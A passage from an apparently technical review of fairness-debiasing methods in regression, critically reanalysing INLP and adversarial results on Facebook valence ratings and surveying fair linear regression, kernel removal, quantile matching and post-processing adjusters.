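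INLP's lead over the runner-up, adversarial training with one adversary, is more evenly split. INLP's squared distance is 133 lower, and fairness accounts for 53% of that difference. If the fairness figures are reliable, then INLP was fairer than adversarial training.

INLP and the two adversarial methods, which don't need the target to remove gender, take the top three places for both accuracy and fairness. The four methods below them all rely on the quantile bins. The two adversarial methods are among the most complex in the comparison, so the table supports a preference for methods that don't need bins at least as well as it supports a preference for linear ones.

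None of the methods was designed to narrow the Pearson gap. Han and colleagues don't report the correlation for each gender or how much men's and women's ratings vary. Correlation tends to be lower in a group whose ratings vary less, so part of the 15-point gap could come from the posts rather than the model.

### What the ± figures measure

INLP's standard deviation of 0.00 probably reflects a single run rather than stable results. In *FairLib*, which describes the software behind the experiments, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) also report no spread for INLP. They explain that they ran it only once because its results for a given number of rounds depend heavily on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

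Both papers report INLP on the same dataset of happy and sad tweets, which gives a rough idea of how much its fairness score can vary between experiments. The score is 82.04 in one paper and 85.60 in the other, a difference of 3.6 points. This is slightly larger than INLP's whole gain in fairness on the Facebook posts, which was 3.4 points. Some of the difference between the tweet scores may be due to different experimental settings rather than chance.

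The other methods' standard deviations are also too small to describe variation between the five test sets. Each test set has about 577 posts, or roughly 290 per gender. The standard error of a correlation r estimated from n posts is about (1 − r²)/√n, which is 0.034 for r = 0.65 and n = 290. The gap between two such correlations has a standard error of about 0.048, or 5 points on the fairness scale. Standard deviations across test sets should therefore be around 5, but the reported ones range from 0.33 to 0.91. They probably describe repeated training runs scored on the same posts, as they do in the tweet experiments. If so, they leave out the uncertainty from having so few posts.

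INLP and the untreated model were tested on the same posts, so some of the sampling error cancels when they are compared, and more of it cancels the more similar their predictions are. If their predictions have a correlation of 0.85, the standard error of INLP's 3.4-point gain in fairness is about 1.5 points over all 2,883 posts, or 3.3 points over a single test set, which puts the gain between one and a little over two standard errors. The 7.1-point gain in accuracy is more secure, at four standard errors even on a single test set, though this calculation ignores variation between training runs.

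### Where did INLP remove the 200 directions?

Each INLP round normally removes one direction. *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel's web page on the method, reports that hiding gender in word vectors from a classifier required removing 35 directions. Two hundred directions is a lot by comparison, and the effect of removing them depends on which layer they came from.

If INLP removed 200 independent directions from the 768 numbers BERT produces, 568 dimensions would remain. If it removed them from the network's hidden layer, which has only 200 units, none would remain, so every post would get the same prediction and the correlation would be undefined. INLP's correlation was 0.70, so it can't have removed 200 independent directions from the hidden layer.

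Han and colleagues write that INLP first learns dense representations and then projects them, which suggests that they apply it to the hidden layer. The settings also suggest this, because the number of INLP classifiers matches the number of units in each hidden layer. Both are 300 in the classification experiments and 200 in the regression experiment. The number of rounds may therefore be a maximum set by the width of the layer. In *FairLib*, Han and colleagues treat the number of rounds as a setting that trades accuracy against fairness, and choose such settings by DTO. They may have done the same here, producing up to 200 versions of the model, each with one more direction removed, and keeping the one that did best on the validation data. The paper does not give the number of rounds used for the published result.

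How to interpret the result depends on which layer INLP was applied to. If it was applied to the hidden layer, its predictions still came from a non-linear network like the untreated model, and only the removal step and the refitted final layer were linear. If it was applied directly to BERT's output and followed by a linear regression, the comparison was between a linear model and several neural networks.

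### Does a linear method suit small data?

Han and colleagues suggest that INLP performed best because its linear structure suits a small dataset better, while the deeper methods appear to overfit, meaning they learn accidental features of the training posts. This is plausible because the small network fits about 154,000 adjustable weights to about 2,300 training posts, whereas a linear regression on BERT's output fits 769. The untreated network's accuracy also varied more between runs than any other method's.

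An older result adds some support. In 2016, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues predicted valence with a linear regression on the words in each post, using a penalty on large weights. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.650 with the true ratings, compared with 0.634 for the untreated network. The comparison is not exact, because the 2016 model used ten-fold cross-validation and so trained on 90% of the posts instead of 80%. Even so, a network built on BERT should have clearly outperformed a regression on word counts.

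But the table contains no untreated *linear* model on BERT's output, so we can't tell whether INLP's accuracy came from removing gender or from using a simpler model. If a linear regression on the same BERT vectors, with nothing removed, also had a correlation of 0.70 and a Pearson gap of 0.115, then INLP would have contributed nothing, and the lesson would be to use a simpler model on small datasets.

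Overfitting also doesn't fully explain the rest of the table. Adversarial training adds a second model to the same network, yet its accuracy was within about a point of INLP's and six points above the untreated network's, so depth alone can't have been the problem. The adversary may have regularised the network by discouraging it from fitting some accidental patterns. Overfitting would make accuracy much higher on the training posts than on new ones, but Han and colleagues don't report training accuracy.

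Linear models can overfit too, and removing directions helps with this whatever they encode. For ordinary least squares with normally distributed features, the expected squared error on new data is roughly

σ² · n/(n − p)

where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of training examples and p is the number of features. With 2,300 posts, this is 1.50σ² for 768 features and 1.33σ² for 568. Removing 200 directions that carry no information about valence would therefore reduce the error by about 12%. Going from the untreated network to INLP, the share of variance left unexplained (1 − r²) fell from 0.60 to 0.50, or by 16%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the untreated model is a network and a penalty on large weights would shrink the benefit. But they show that having fewer dimensions can matter as much as the effect to be explained. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found something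 similar with word vectors, where random projections reproduced an improvement that had seemed to come from removing gender.

Tuning may have contributed as well. The untreated model and reweighting had no extra settings to tune, and they have the two lowest accuracies in the table. The methods with 40 or more tuning trials were all more accurate, and so was INLP, whose number of rounds could be chosen from many values. Tuning the untreated model's learning rate or weight penalty might have raised its accuracy too.

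Three additional models would separate most of these explanations:

- A linear regression on BERT's output, with a penalty on large weights, would measure the effect of using a simpler model.
- The trained network with its final layer refitted but no directions removed would measure the effect of refitting.
- The same network with randomly chosen directions removed would measure the effect of having fewer dimensions.

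Any advantage that INLP kept over all three would be much better evidence that removing gender information helped.

### The second set of results

In an appendix, Han and colleagues report a second regression experiment, which they describe as predicting arousal. They use several measures of error, including mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE), and include downsampling, which is missing from the main table.

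| Method | Pearson | Pearson gap | MAE | MAE gap | RMSE | RMSE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Downsampling | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| Reweighting | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| INLP | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| One adversary | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Several adversaries | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
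| FairBatch | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| EO_CLA | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| EO_GLB | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

INLP has the largest Pearson gap here but the smallest gaps in absolute and squared error, so it is either the least fair method or the fairest, depending on the criterion. This differs from the earlier work Han and colleagues cite, in which evaluations under different fairness criteria were highly correlated.

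INLP ranks first on DTO in the main experiment but fourth in the second, where its DTO, calculated from the Pearson columns, is about 35.2. FairBatch and adversarial training with one adversary both score 33.5, and adversarial training with several adversaries scores 33.7.

Most of these Pearson gaps are close to what chance would produce. If a model were equally accurate for men and women, test sets of this size would still show an average gap of about 0.04. The standard deviations of the gaps are 0.04 to 0.06, so the difference between 0.06 for the untreated model and 0.09 for INLP is weak evidence that INLP widened the gap. The drop in the RMSE gap from 0.09 to 0.04 is stronger evidence of an effect, since the standard deviation is 0.02 for both. Chance would produce an RMSE gap of about 0.04, so INLP may have removed nearly all of the real difference.

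### Arousal or valence?

The errors in the appendix are too small for arousal. A set of predictions whose correlation with the target is r must have a root mean squared error of at least

SD(Y) · √(1 − r²)

where SD(Y) is the standard deviation of the target. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues report each rater's standard deviation and the correlation between raters, which give the standard deviation of the average rating. It is 1.98 for arousal and 1.19 for valence. With a correlation of 0.67, the error for arousal would have to be at least 1.47, but the appendix gives 0.92 or 0.93. For valence the minimum is 0.88, which fits.

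The downsampled model shows the same thing more simply. Its predictions have no correlation with the ratings, so its error can't be much below the standard deviation of the ratings. Its error of 1.23 is close to the standard deviation for valence and far below the one for arousal.

The correlations are also suspiciously low. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' linear model had a correlation of 0.85 with arousal, and exclamation marks alone had a correlation of 0.77. No method in the appendix exceeds 0.67.

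Either Han and colleagues rescaled the arousal ratings without mentioning it, or the appendix contains mislabeled valence results. Rescaling would explain the small errors but not the low correlations, so mislabeling seems more likely. If so, the paper has two conflicting sets of valence results. The untreated model's accuracy is almost the same in both (0.634 and 0.63), but its Pearson gap is 0.148 in one and 0.06 in the other.

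The two tables may differ because the main one reports repeated runs on a single test set, while the appendix covers all five. This would explain why the standard deviations of the Pearson gap are around 0.05 in the appendix and ten times smaller in the main table, and why INLP's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.04 in the appendix and 0.00 in the main table. If so, the appendix is more reliable, and INLP does not come first in it. The published figures alone can't confirm this explanation.

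### Why downsampling failed

Han and colleagues attribute downsampling's zero correlation to very uneven group sizes. Such uneven sizes are unlikely if they downsampled within the four bins, because the numbers of men and women are nearly equal. Women's posts have higher valence on average, but a moderate difference wouldn't empty any of the eight gender-by-bin cells. If women's ratings averaged half a point higher and both groups' ratings followed bell curves, the smallest cell would contain about 200 of the 2,300 training posts. Cutting every cell to that size would leave about 1,650 posts, which is plenty for learning something about valence.

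The model instead learned nothing. Its error is about what predicting the average rating for every post would give, and its correlation varied between tests by only 0.04, the amount expected from chance. A possible cause is that the downsampling used the raw ratings instead of the bins. Seventeen possible ratings and two genders make 34 cells, and very few posts are likely to have ratings near 1 or 9. One empty cell would leave no training data. Whatever the cause, this result is poor evidence against downsampling in regression.

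### The same methods on tweets and biographies

INLP did much worse in the same paper's main binary classification test, which involved labelling tweets as happy or sad, with dialect as the protected attribute. In the training set of 100,000 tweets, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. Accuracy is the percentage of correct labels, and fairness is 100 minus the typical gap in true positive rates between dialects.

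| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.49 | 60.79 | 47.90 |
| Downsampling | 75.92 | 86.88 | 27.43 |
| Reweighting | 75.96 | 86.18 | 27.73 |
| INLP | 73.18 | 82.04 | 32.28 |
| One adversary | 75.12 | 90.40 | 26.67 |
| Several adversaries | 75.65 | 89.94 | 26.34 |
| FairBatch | 74.96 | 90.49 | 26.79 |
| EO_CLA | 75.09 | 90.70 | 26.59 |
| EO_GLB | 75.60 | 89.83 | 26.43 |

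INLP is the weakest debiasing method on the tweets by all three measures. The other seven have DTO scores between 26 and 28. INLP still made the model much fairer, and fairness accounts for 97% of its reduction in squared distance. On the Facebook posts, fairness accounts for only 16% of the reduction, and INLP mainly coincided with better predictions.

INLP may well have done poorly on tweets because it isn't designed to remove non-linear information about dialect, which adversarial training can remove. The fact that INLP doesn't use the target can't explain the result, because the adversarial methods don't use it either and were among the best.

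Han and colleagues also varied the make-up of the training tweets. When they changed the association between mood and dialect but kept the moods balanced, every debiasing method except INLP performed about equally well throughout. When they made one mood much more common than the other, reweighting and EO_GLB had the best accuracy and DTO. Both methods account for imbalance between classes as well as groups.

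On the third task, predicting professions from biographies, the ranking changed again. When Han and colleagues varied only the gender balance within professions, the adversarial methods did best, which they attribute to these methods not needing the classes. EO_GLB did best when both the professions and the genders were unbalanced. INLP's fairness again depended more on the training data than the other methods' fairness did. They conclude that no debiasing method is best under all conditions, which fits their results better than a general preference for linear methods.

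Dataset size alone doesn't determine INLP's rank among debiasing methods. Its failure with 100,000 tweets and success with 2,883 posts fits the idea that it suits small datasets, but it ranked higher on biographies than on tweets, although the standard biography dataset is larger, with about 257,000 training examples. In *FairLib*, Han and colleagues tested eight methods on both classification tasks. INLP came last on tweets, with a DTO of 30.30, and fifth on biographies, with 21.04, where the best method scored 18.73 and the worst 23.86. The tasks also differ in their pretrained representations, number of classes and strength of association between target and attribute. Training the same models on random subsets of one dataset would isolate the effect of size.

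No one seems to have published a replication of the Facebook experiment, so the evidence for INLP on this task still comes from what was probably a single run.

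## Other evidence on simple and complex methods

Han and colleagues credited INLP's success on the Facebook posts to its simplicity. But a debiasing method can be simple in three different respects:

- The predictor can be linear, so that it adds up weighted features instead of passing them through a neural network.
- The removal of the protected attribute can be linear, even if a non-linear model then makes the prediction.
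- The fairness step can be a light correction to the outputs of a finished model, however complex that model is.

Researchers have tested each kind of simplicity against alternatives, but rarely in the same experiment.

### Linear regression with a limit on the protected attribute

Fair linear regression goes back at least to 2013, when Calders and colleagues set out to control an attribute's effect on the predictions. In 2018, Komiyama and colleagues proposed a version that accepts any number of protected attributes, continuous or categorical.

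Their method uses two regressions, with every variable measured from its average. The first predicts each feature from the protected attribute a and keeps the residual u, which is the part of the feature that a does not linearly predict. The second predicts the target from both: ŷ = αa + βu. Because a and u are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions splits into two parts, and the attribute's share is

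R² = Var(αa) / [Var(αa) + Var(βu)]

The user chooses a maximum r for this share, from 0 to 1, and an algorithm looks for the α and β that give the lowest squared error while keeping the share at or below r.

Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, replace the constraint with a ridge penalty on α alone:

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − αaᵢ − βuᵢ)² + λα²

The coefficient β keeps its ordinary least-squares value at any penalty, so searching over the single number λ is enough to meet the ceiling. If ordinary least squares already meets the ceiling, λ is zero.

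In the earlier Gaussian example, A is standardised age, X = A + E₁ and Y = X + E₂. The residual is X − A, and ordinary least squares gives α = β = 1, so age accounts for half the variance of the predictions.

| Ceiling r | Method | Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Either | X | 1 |
| 0.2 | Ridge penalty | X − A/2 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | Constraint | 1.2(X − A/2) | 1.2 |
| 0 | Either | X − A | 2 |

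For a linear model that has the attribute as an input, a ceiling of 0 gives the same predictor as linearly removing the attribute with LEACE and then refitting the linear regression.

A ceiling of 0 guarantees only that the predictions and the attribute are uncorrelated, although Scutari and colleagues equate it with demographic parity. The example contradicts their argument that a stronger penalty brings the model closer to equalized odds, which they call equality of opportunity. They measure the violation by regressing the predictions on the target and the attribute, then dividing the variance of the attribute's term by the variance of the fitted values. The result is 0.17 without a penalty, 0 at r = 0.2 and 0.5 under full enforcement (r = 0), about three times the violation with no penalty.

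### How the linear methods compared

Scutari and colleagues tested the two methods on five datasets covering 810 US communities, 5,855 COMPAS defendants, 4,908 participants in a US labour survey, respondents to a survey of US law students, and 1,000 German loan applicants. They measured fairness by the attribute's share of variance, set ceilings on that share from 0 to 0.5, and ran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times. The ridge version needs no tuning once the user has chosen a ceiling. It had a lower prediction error than the constrained version on all five datasets at every ceiling above 0, though the difference was negligible for the communities and the loan applicants.

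This lead can't come from a better objective. The ridge solution always satisfies the constraint, so an exact solution to the constrained problem must have a training error at least as low, as in the example (1.2 compared with 1.25). Yet the ridge version also had the lower training error on the labour, law school and German data, so the constrained algorithm must have missed its optimum there. Scutari and colleagues point to protected attributes that nearly duplicate one another and to the algorithm's assumption that the ceiling is always binding. The experiments show that the ridge version is easier to compute reliably, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

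A third linear method, from Zafar and colleagues, limits the covariance between the predictions and each protected attribute separately. At a limit of zero, it predicted the same value for everybody. This also looks like a numerical failure, although Scutari and colleagues explain it by saying that the method can use only features that are uncorrelated with every protected attribute. The limit applies to the weighted sum of the features, so correlated features can stay if their correlations cancel out. Many such combinations exist in the communities data, which has 101 features and two protected attributes.

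They also implemented a linear regression with a mutual-information penalty, proposed by Steinberg and colleagues, and ran it on three of the datasets. The ridge version had lower error at ceilings below 0.1.

In their own experiments, Komiyama and colleagues computed the residuals by ridge regression instead of ordinary least squares, a flaw that leaves some of the protected attribute in the residuals. In a simulation by Scutari and colleagues, this distorted the attribute's share of variance by 3% to 5% at the lowest ceilings and by up to 16% at a ceiling of 0.10. The corrected results still largely agreed with the original ones.

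These experiments include an untreated simple model, because the ridge version becomes ordinary least squares when the ceiling is loose. But every regression model in them is linear, so they help in choosing between linear methods but don't show whether any of those methods could match a neural network.

### Linear against kernel removal

Störck and colleagues compared linear and non-linear removal directly. They predicted incomes in Montana from education, working hours and other characteristics, with age as the protected attribute. Both versions applied null-space projection and then used support vector regression with a radial kernel, a non-linear model. The linear version projected the original features, and the non-linear version projected the kernel's much longer vectors.

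The experiments used five-fold cross-validation and measured accuracy by mean absolute error. They used three measures of fairness: the maximal correlation between predictions and age, a comparison of average predictions at different ages with the overall average, and the pairwise version of equalized odds.

At first, both versions became fairer, though the linear one gained less per round. The linear version then stopped getting fairer, even after 200 rounds, while its error kept rising. The kernel version's error rose too, but it kept getting fairer. The difference was clearest on maximal correlation and pairwise fairness, and much smaller on the measure that compares averages.

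This is good evidence that linear removal can leave behind information that a non-linear model will use. It is weaker evidence against INLP as Han and colleagues used it, because a linear layer follows the projection there, so the guarantee of equal average predictions still holds. Störck and colleagues included the untreated support vector regression and a model that always predicts the average, but they did not include linear regression, with or without removal. Linear removal followed by a linear predictor might have been fairer at the same error, or too inaccurate to be useful.

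The number of rounds is also puzzling, because 200 exact projections would leave nothing in any dataset with 200 columns or fewer. The linear version was modified for numerical stability, which may have changed how much each round removed.

### Kernel removal against a penalised network

Störck and colleagues also compared kernel removal with two rivals that penalise dependence during training. One is Mary and colleagues' neural network with its maximal-correlation penalty. The other is an older version of kernel ridge regression with a kernel-based dependence penalty. The results differed between datasets:

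- For crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with the percentage of Black residents protected, both rivals did better on maximal correlation under strong debiasing. The margin was much smaller on the other two measures. Under weak debiasing, kernel removal with support vector regression was slightly ahead.
- For Montana incomes, kernel removal with support vector regression was generally the best. Kernel removal with ridge regression did worse than the older kernel method, but both beat the neural network, even on the maximal correlation that the network penalises.
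- For commuting times in Montana, most methods were no more accurate than predicting the average, even before debiasing. Kernel removal with support vector regression was the exception, and it also became considerably fairer.

Support vector regression's lead may be partly due to how the experiment measured error. The model approximately minimises absolute error, so it estimates the median, whereas kernel ridge regression minimises squared error and estimates the mean. Incomes and commuting times usually have a few very large values, which pull the mean above the median. A model that predicted the median for everyone would then have a lower mean absolute error than one that predicted the mean, even though it uses no information about individuals. Adding that constant model to the comparison would show how much of the lead comes from this effect.

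Tuning was also uneven. Störck and colleagues ran a grid search for the untreated kernel models but kept the network's original design, with hidden layers of 100 and 80 units, for all three datasets. A larger network did no better, so size probably doesn't explain the network's results, but the learning rate and the length of training could still have hurt them. In any case, the comparison is between non-linear methods, and the method that did best on two of the three datasets is a kernel method that few people would call simple.

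### Matching quantiles after training

A correction after training can be very light. For demographic parity under squared error, the best one is the rank-by-rank averaging described earlier, also known as quantile matching. Suppose a trained model predicts salaries for four women and four men:

| Rank within group | Prediction for the woman | Prediction for the man | Matched prediction for both |
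|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $38,000 | $46,000 | $42,000 |
| Second | $42,000 | $54,000 | $48,000 |
| Third | $50,000 | $58,000 | $54,000 |
| Highest | $62,000 | $82,000 | $72,000 |

Before matching, one woman and three men have predictions above $52,000. Afterwards, two of each do, and the numbers are equal at every other cutoff too. For a new applicant, the method finds the share of their own group with lower predictions and reads off the averaged value at that rank. If Q₀ and Q₁ give each group's prediction at rank u, and r₀ and r₁ are the groups' shares of the population, the matched prediction is

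Q(u) = r₀Q₀(u) + r₁Q₁(u)

*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what should replace this average for other losses. In Poisson regression, which predicts counts on a logarithmic scale, one averages the expected counts, not their logarithms. For absolute error, the best common value is the median of a mixture of the two groups' outcome distributions, and there is generally no formula for this median.

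Their general method doesn't need one. It trains a model for each group, converts each prediction into a rank from 0 to 1 within its group, and fits a single increasing curve from rank to true outcome, using whatever loss the user chooses. People at the same rank get the same prediction, so the groups' prediction distributions match apart from sampling error.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets, each with 100 random splits into training and test data. They measured unfairness by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions. On the 1,994 communities, with four racial categories, they predicted the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of crime. The method had a lower prediction loss than an earlier correction for quantile regression, and a low KS distance. On health survey data from 12,766 people,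 they predicted the number of daily activities for which a person depends on help, with marital status as the protected attribute. Here they compared the method only with Poisson regression without a fairness correction, and they report that it balanced accuracy and fairness better.

One version of the curve needs no tuning. The other is a smooth spline, tuned by cross-validation over up to 110 combinations of settings. Both experiments include an untreated standard regression, so they show what the correction adds to a simple model. But neither includes a method that enforces fairness during training, so they can't show that a correction is as good as a more complex approach.

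### When correcting a good regressor is optimal

There is a theoretical reason to expect that a correction can be enough. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) studies how quickly the error of the best possible fair method falls as the sample grows. This error is the average squared distance from the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity. A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a lower worst-case error over a given class of possible data distributions.

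Let E_ord(n) be the minimax error of ordinary regression with n examples, E_fair(n) the minimax error under demographic parity, and E_match(n) a bound on the error from estimating the quantile-matching curves. If each group's sample is roughly in proportion to its weight in the error, the theorem implies

E_ord(n) ≤ E_fair(n) ≤ C · [E_ord(n) + E_match(n)]

for some constant C. The method that achieves the upper bound trains an optimal ordinary regression on half of the data and estimates the matching curves on the other half. If the matching error falls at least as fast as the regression error, the method is optimal up to a constant factor, and no amount of fairness machinery during training could improve the rate.

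The matching error usually falls faster than the regression error, because the matching curves depend only on the original prediction, whereas the regression may depend on many features. By the standard rates for functions with two derivatives, the squared error of a regression on ten features falls as n^(−2/7), and that of a one-dimensional curve as n^(−4/5), ignoring logarithms. With a hundred times as much data, the squared regression error falls by a factor of 3.7 and the squared matching error by a factor of 40. Fukuchi expects this to be typical of high-dimensional data such as text and images.

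The theorem has several conditions:

- The class of distributions must build in no knowledge of how the distributions of features and outcomes are related, or of how the groups differ.
- The slope of each matching curve must stay between 1/L and L for some constant L, and C grows with L. The bound is therefore loose if one group's predictions are much more tightly bunched than another's.
- The predictions must satisfy a technical inequality that rules out, for example, a distribution split into separate clusters.
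- The model must know each person's group at prediction time.

Optimality here concerns only the rate at which error falls as the sample grows, so two methods that share a rate can still differ considerably in accuracy with 2,000 examples. Demographic parity itself holds only in the limit of large samples. Fukuchi also warns that the matching step may be hard to compute, because the estimated curves have to fit together exactly. Chzhen and colleagues proved an earlier result in 2020 for plain quantile averaging. It needs stronger assumptions, and its bound on the matching error falls only as n^(−1/2), though this is still faster than the regression error falls in the ten-feature example.

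The theorem supports applying a simple correction to a predictor that may itself be complex. The underlying regression has to be optimal for the data, and for text that may well require a large neural network.

### The fairness adjuster

Quantile matching enforces one definition of fairness. The "fairness adjuster" that Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, propose can use any fairness penalty that one would otherwise add during training, including an adversary. It takes a finished model's predictions ŷ and trains a second model g to change them as little as possible while reducing the penalty:

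minimise Σᵢ g(xᵢ)² + λ · Penalty(ŷ + g)

The corrected prediction is ŷ + g(x). With an adversary whose only input is the predictions, this step doesn't need the true targets. A bank that knows its customers' protected attributes could therefore buy a credit model from a supplier and adjust it on those customers without waiting to see who repays.

Adversarial debiasing instead trains one model h to minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − hᵢ)² + λ · Penalty(h). Eberhard and colleagues prove that the two approaches give identical predictions if every model is an ordinary least-squares regression on the same features, no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, and the penalty is convex. A short argument shows why. Least squares leaves residuals y − ŷ that are uncorrelated with every linear function of the features, so for any linear model h,

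Σᵢ (yᵢ − hᵢ)² = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − hᵢ)²

The first term on the right is fixed once the original model is trained, so the objective of staying close to the true targets differs only by a constant from that of staying close to the original predictions. Minimizing one also minimizes the other.

This argument doesn't assume convexity, which a realistic adversary can violate. For example, a fully trained linear adversary in effect penalises the squared correlation between the predictions and the attribute, which isn't a convex function of the predictions. The two approaches still have the same best solutions in that case, but training may stop at different ones.

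For other models, Eberhard and colleagues assume that both approaches reach their best solutions and are equally fair. The adjuster's extra squared error is then at most

2 Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ − (hᵢ − ŷᵢ))

This is small if the original model is accurate, if the two approaches make similar changes, or if the original model's errors are unrelated to the difference between those changes. If the original model predicts the true average outcome for people with given features, its errors are unrelated to any function of the features, so in a large sample the adjuster loses almost nothing. Like Fukuchi's theorem, this result depends on the quality of the original model. If that model is systematically wrong about some people, the adjuster treats its wrong predictions as correct, whereas adversarial debiasing can still learn from the targets.

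Eberhard and colleagues ran experiments only on classification, so the support for regression is theoretical. They used boosted trees on three standard datasets, with 50 random seeds and five-fold cross-validation. They tuned the untreated model by Bayesian search and reused its settings for both fair models, then searched for the penalty weight that made the groups' rates of favourable predictions equal. This condition is demographic parity, though they call it equalized odds.

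| Dataset | Untreated accuracy | Adversarial debiasing | Fairness adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (1,000 people) | 70.6% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Adult (48,000 people) | 80.4% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| COMPAS | 66.3% | 65.9% | 65.8% |

The two fair methods perform almost equally throughout. The German result is uninformative because 700 of the 1,000 loans are good. Predicting that every applicant is a good risk would be 70% accurate and give every group the same rate, so both fair models did slightly worse than that constant prediction. The experiments included untreated boosted trees but no untreated linear model.

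### Quantile matching during training

*OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) moves quantile matching back into training by adding a penalty to gradient boosting with decision trees. The penalty is λ times the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the average squared gap between the two groups' predictions at equal ranks.

Each new tree depends on how the loss changes with each person's prediction. If a woman's current prediction is z, and the man at the same rank has the prediction T(z), the penalty contributes

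λ · (2/n_w) · (z − T(z))

where n_w is the number of women. In the salary table, the woman at the second rank has a prediction of $42,000 and the matching man $54,000, so the penalty pushes her prediction up and his down. The squared error pulls both back towards the true salaries. Trees give identical predictions to everyone in the same leaf, which makes ranks ambiguous, so Shilova and colleagues derived a version of the gradient that allows for ties. Unlike quantile matching after training, the finished model doesn't need to know anyone's group.

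They report one regression experiment, on the 1,994 communities. The groups were communities where the share of Black residents was above 23% and those where it was below. The table gives averages over five-fold cross-validation, multiplied by 100, with the crime rate on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein-2 distance | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated boosting | 9.0 ± 0.5 | 30.1 ± 1.1 | 67.0 ± 4.0 |
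| OT-FairBoost | 13.3 ± 1.2 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 9.7 ± 3.9 |
| Quantile matching after training | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 5.9 ± 2.1 |
| Another correction (W1Post) | 17.9 ± 0.7 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 75.8 ± 4.0 |

OT-FairBoost and quantile matching perform about equally well. OT-FairBoost has slightly lower error, quantile matching has the lower KS distance, and their Wasserstein distances are equal. Measuring absolute error slightly disadvantages quantile matching, because averaging quantiles is optimal for squared error instead. However, OT-FairBoost, the more complex method, does about as well without using each community's group at prediction time, which is a real achievement.

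How fair W1Post appears depends heavily on the fairness measure. Its Wasserstein distance is almost as low as the other methods', but its KS distance is higher than the untreated model's. Its predictions must be so tightly bunched that the groups' predicted crime rates differ only slightly but hardly overlap, so a well-placed cutoff would separate the groups almost completely.

Shilova and colleagues tried 100 random configurations of each method and reported the one with the best weighted score, which gives accuracy a weight of 75% and the Wasserstein distance 25%. Each method therefore got the same amount of tuning, but a different weighting could have favoured a different method, especially since the lead was only 0.6 points (89.7 compared with 89.1). The experiment also didn't include linear regression, with or without debiasing, so it can't show whether a dataset of this size needs boosted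 trees.
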